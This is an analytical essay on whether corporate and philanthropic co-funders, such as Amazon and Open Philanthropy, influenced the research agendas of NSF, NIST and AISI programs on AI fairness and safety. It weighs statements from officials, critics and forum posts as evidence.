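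AISI's application form made every team choose a priority area, so AISI should be able to report how many of the 800 applications, the 101 on the shortlist and the 60 winners were in each area, without naming any rejected applicants. If interpretability made up 20% of applications, 20% of the shortlist and 40% of awards, its share would have grown in the final selection, when co-funders were allowed to add their own scores. If its share had already doubled on the shortlist, AISI's own researchers would be the more likely cause.

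Comparing neighboring NSF programs' awards for research on the safety of learning systems over several years before and after Open Philanthropy's gift would help show whether the agency had moved its own money. A rise in every program would be harder to interpret, because public interest in AI could have increased all such research at the same time.

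## What officials, funders and critics have said

Award lists don't show who shaped a call for proposals, but some of the people who discussed it beforehand could say. Program officers and co-funders' staff know the most about those talks, but both have reasons to play down outside influence. The agency wants to look independent, and the co-funder wants people to trust the program. A co-funder's supporters may exaggerate its role to give it credit. Reviewers and grantees usually see only their own part of the process. Outside critics mostly rely on published documents, and many would like the money or attention to go elsewhere.

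### The dispute over Amazon in 2019

The best-known criticism of Fairness in AI came from Yochai Benkler, a Harvard law professor and co-director of the university's Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society. He wrote in *Nature* in May 2019, when researchers were preparing proposals for the program's first round. As quoted in the Berkman Klein Center's *Don't let industry write the rules for AI* (2019), he accepted that companies' input was essential but said they could not keep the power they had gained "to frame research on how their systems impact society".

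Benkler saw a wider pattern, according to AIwire's *NSF Gets Pushback on AI Ethics Research*. Facebook had paid for an AI ethics center at the Technical University of Munich, and Google had set up an AI ethics board that it soon abandoned. Benkler wanted governments to fund this kind of research themselves and to make companies share data with publicly funded researchers through protected databases. In comments to *WIRED*, quoted in the Berkman Klein Center's *How Tech Companies Are Shaping the Rules Governing AI* (2019), Benkler called government "an indispensable counterweight to industry power". Benkler had no part in the talks between NSF and Amazon, so these comments are an argument about companies' incentives, not a firsthand account of who wrote the call.

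NSF replied in an email to AIwire, repeating the promise in the call that Amazon would have no role in selecting proposals. It added that the results would be open to everyone, that many other organizations stood to benefit, and that Amazon's researchers could advise a project only with the grantee's consent. The promise about selection is believable because NSF had publicly committed to it in the call and its program staff would have known if it was false.

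But the reply did not address Benkler's complaint, which was about framing. Suppose a funder requests proposals on how to make face recognition equally accurate for all groups, but not on whether the police should use it at all. Even if a panel with no ties to any company picked the best proposals, every winner would still work on the question that suits a company selling the software.

In its reply, NSF argued that partnerships with companies bring "pressing, real-world" challenges to university researchers. This gives Benkler some support, because NSF was counting companies' influence on research questions as a benefit. But NSF was describing its partnerships in general, and the passage doesn't show that Amazon supplied any of the topics in this call.

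Henry Kautz, who headed the NSF division that ran the program, told Nextgov in 2021 that NSF used its standard peer review and alone chose the winners, while Amazon sent its money separately and offered the winners advice. He said a partnership "seemed natural" given the two organizations' "mutual interest", but did not explain who approached whom or who proposed the topics in the call. NSF had already been funding research on fairness "for some time", which makes it less likely that Amazon brought the subject to the agency.

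Kautz had a reason to present the partnership favorably, since another round of awards was still to come, but some of Kautz's claims can be checked against the awards. The 2021 winners included projects on bias in hiring and on criminal justice, subjects the 2019 call did not list among its areas of application. Unless NSF added them to the 2020 call, applicants and reviewers were willing to go beyond the listed examples.

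### How supporters of AI safety approached NSF

In early 2022 a group of AI safety supporters tried to influence NSF's choice of topics without offering money. NSF had asked the public to suggest topics for its Convergence Accelerator, a program that funds teams working on practical problems. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Action*, recruited people to send separate but coordinated replies in favor of AI safety.

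The post quotes an email from Shiri Dori-Hacohen, a researcher with an NSF grant. According to Dori-Hacohen, a large group of grantees had coordinated their replies to an earlier request of this kind, and this led NSF to choose disinformation as one of two topics for 2021. The topic brought $9 million in federal funding, some of it for Dori-Hacohen's own research. This is a rare account by a grantee of how NSF chose a topic. Dori-Hacohen could know that the group had written to NSF, but probably not why NSF agreed. Disinformation was a prominent public issue at the time, so the agency might have chosen it anyway. Dori-Hacohen was also trying to recruit volunteers, which was a reason to make coordinated replies sound effective.

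Several people who replied to the post worried that NSF would change the field, not that the field would change NSF. One expected the agency to fund something "called 'AI safety'" that had little to do with the problem, because its reviewers would have impressive qualifications but understand the subject poorly. The same commenter expected established academics to then describe their existing work as safety research. Another commenter, Habryka, had talked to several people who had accepted money from NSF or other government bodies, and thought that all of them regretted it and had found that the funding distorted their research. This is second-hand evidence from an opponent of the plan, but it suggests that some people close to the field did not expect NSF to be easy to influence.

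A supporter of the campaign suggested asking NSF to fund only mechanistic interpretability, one branch of interpretability research. This would have left less room for projects that were about safety in name only. It would also have left reviewers with much less to decide once applications arrived.

The campaign's supporters wanted legitimacy as well as money. In the discussion of the same post on another forum, LessWrong (*Action*), one of them wrote that AI safety received very little federal funding and that NSF grants would make the field look more legitimate. A funder with that aim might accept a broad call, because NSF's name on the program would add legitimacy even if the funder would not have picked many of the projects.

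The call for Safe Learning-Enabled Systems, a separate program, appeared in February 2023. A LessWrong announcement, *$20 million in NSF grants for safety research*, said the call followed "a year of negotiation" and thanked Open Philanthropy, whose support had been "essential to creating this opportunity". The writer seems to have known about the talks, which must have begun at about the time of the Convergence Accelerator campaign. In a year, the two sides could have discussed topics and wording in detail, but they could also have spent the time on budgets and legal checks.

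If the gift really was essential, the National Science Foundation (NSF) had a poor alternative to accepting it, and in Romer and Rosenthal's model Open Philanthropy could have asked for a great deal in return. But a public thank-you is weak evidence that the gift was essential. When NSF officials announced the first awards, they presented the program as a sign of "NSF's commitment" to safety. NSF also had its own grounds for acting. One commenter on the 2022 campaign pointed out that the government's 2019 plan for AI research already covered long-term safety and the alignment of AI with human values.

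The announcement also discussed a clause in NSF's call that excluded proposals that improve safety mainly by improving ordinary performance. The writer took this to rule out research with high "capabilities externalities", meaning that it makes AI systems more powerful as a side effect, a common worry among AI safety researchers. A commenter replied that the clause was narrower and did not clearly exclude, for example, a tool that explains how a model works but is more useful for building stronger models than for making them safe. If Open Philanthropy asked for a ban on such side effects, it got only part of what it wanted. NSF could equally have written the clause on its own, to keep ordinary machine-learning projects out of a safety program.

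None of these sources describes how a call was drafted. Kautz and the announcement come closest, but neither says who wrote the first version or what the partners changed. There is no known first-hand account by a reviewer in either program.

### The House committee's letter to NIST

On December 14, 2023, six members of Congress wrote to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency setting up the US AI Safety Institute. The six, three from each party, led the House Science Committee and two of its subcommittees, according to the Office of Rep. Valerie Foushee's *Science Committee Leaders Stress Importance of Diligence in NIST AI Safety Research* (2023). Nextgov's *House lawmakers press for transparency in NIST's new AI grant funding* (2023) reported that they were concerned the institute might fund outside organizations whose research was not guaranteed to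 be transparent.

Politico's *Congress warns science agency over AI grant to tech-linked think tank* explains what prompted the letter. Heather Vaughan, a spokesperson for the committee's chairman, said NIST staff had told committee staff on November 2 that the agency planned to give AI safety grants to two outside groups, with no apparent competition or public notice. NIST did not mention the plan at a public meeting on November 17 or a briefing for congressional staff on December 11. The lawmakers complained that AI safety groups often "hide behind secrecy" and give no evidence for their claims. They wanted NIST to hold these groups to the same scientific standards as other recipients of federal research money.

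Two anonymous sources told Politico that one of the groups was RAND, a large policy research organization. RAND had received more than $15 million from Open Philanthropy that year for work on AI and biosecurity. The letter did not name either group, but a footnote cited a RAND report as an example of research that had not gone through academic peer review. Vaughan's account of the November briefing is the stronger evidence, because he is a named official and others who attended could have contradicted him. A NIST spokesperson would not say whether staff had mentioned RAND at the briefing.

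NIST told Politico that it was "exploring options for a competitive process" and had not decided anything. It also said, according to AIPressRoom, that it would answer the letter "through the appropriate channels". No formal reply is known. Five days after the letter, NIST asked outside experts and companies for advice on standards for testing AI models, but it is unclear whether the letter prompted this.

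The lawmakers objected more to the procedure than to the institute. In February 2024, three of the six signed a request for another $10 million for the institute, according to *Stevens and Obernolte Request Additional $10 Million to Secure U.S. AI Leadership* (Office of Rep. Haley Stevens, 2024).

Open Philanthropy's influence on NIST's grants would have come through RAND, which it already supported. In Safe Learning-Enabled Systems, by contrast, it was a co-funder. Influence through RAND would have been harder to see in some ways, because a federal grant to RAND need not list RAND's other donors. An open call with merit review would have let other groups compete, but it would not have revealed the connection either.

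### Open Philanthropy's critics and defenders

The main public criticism of Open Philanthropy is about the people it funds rather than its grant programs. In October 2023, Politico reported in *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* that the foundation was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks. The money went through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a non-profit that Open Philanthropy had helped start. A 1970 law on exchanges of government staff allows this arrangement.

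Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, feared that this network would draw lawmakers' attention away from harms AI already causes, such as bias and misinformation. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, called the focus on catastrophe "speculative science fiction" and objected that lawmakers might not know who was paying their advisers. Both critics want more focus on present harms, so they also have a stake in the dispute.

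The funder and its grantees denied that they were pushing one view. Mike Levine, a spokesperson for Open Philanthropy, said the foundation was not actively involved in choosing or placing the fellows and that many of its grantees did not share its concerns about catastrophic risk. Remco Zwetsloot, Horizon's director, said the program did not screen applicants for their beliefs. Politico found a 2022 Open Philanthropy document that partly contradicts this. It said the program was open to applicants who shared the foundation's interest in "global catastrophic risks", but also valued ideological diversity and did not expect a particular worldview.

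The fellowships are weak evidence of what the fellows achieved. The House Science Committee had a Horizon fellow in October 2023, but its leaders wrote to NIST two months later criticizing AI safety research, so the fellow clearly did not control the committee. Politico did not list NSF among the agencies where fellows worked, so its report doesn't connect them to any NSF call for proposals.

Open Philanthropy set aside nearly $3 million for the first group of fellows. By comparison, five large technology companies spent almost $69 million lobbying the federal government in 2022, according to Lazzaro's *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington* (2023). But the companies lobbied on many subjects, and a fellow who works in a senator's office every day may have more influence per dollar than a lobbyist.

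Much of the argument depends on whether attention to one risk takes attention away from another. Venkatasubramanian thought Congress would deal with AI only once. RAND's spokesperson replied that analysts could study catastrophic and other risks at the same time. In a grant program, the answer depends largely on whether the agency has to match the gift from its own budget.

Alexander Berger, the chief executive of Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), said in an interview that philanthropy should pay for safety work because government moves more slowly and companies should not regulate themselves (Smith, 2026, *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*). Smith asked whether safety organizations such as Redwood Research would exist without philanthropy, and Berger answered that they clearly would not. Redwood received $36 million from Coefficient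 Giving in November 2025. Its chief executive advises the Alignment Project, which gives Coefficient Giving an indirect link to that program.

Two of Berger's remarks also support the critics' case. Berger said that regulators could later hire the experts whom philanthropy had trained, which is the kind of influence Venkatasubramanian objected to. Berger also said that philanthropy is well suited to causes with a strong ethical case that would not win a majority vote. That is a reasonable way to spend private money, but in a joint program the same preferences may also influence how public money is spent, and voters have a better claim to a say in that.

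By 2026 the loudest criticism came from the Trump administration. *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Nolan and Forlini, 2026) reports that the Department of War posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism" and that one of its senior officials called the movement's ideology "dangerous". The critics of 2023 thought that talk of catastrophe helped AI companies avoid rules, but these officials opposed regulation and feared that such talk would lead to it. They offered no evidence about grant programs. DARPA, which is part of the same department, is funding research through AI Forge on AI agents whose goals differ from their operators', so an agency's interest in that problem does not reveal who has influenced it.

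Recent statements about company money are less specific. AI Now Institute's *Artificial Power* argues that companies have steered AI research through their strong presence at leading conferences and their control of the computing power that large models need. That could affect which topics agency staff and reviewers consider important, but it is not evidence about any joint program. OpenAI said that its money did not influence selection in the Alignment Project, but its statement does not cover how AISI chose the research agenda. NSF's reply to Benkler also left out how the agenda was set.

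The administration's attacks may matter more for future calls for proposals than for judging past ones. Political appointees now review NSF's calls and awards, so program officers have a reason to avoid partners that senior officials have denounced. Coefficient Giving could still suggest topics informally or fund the research on its own.
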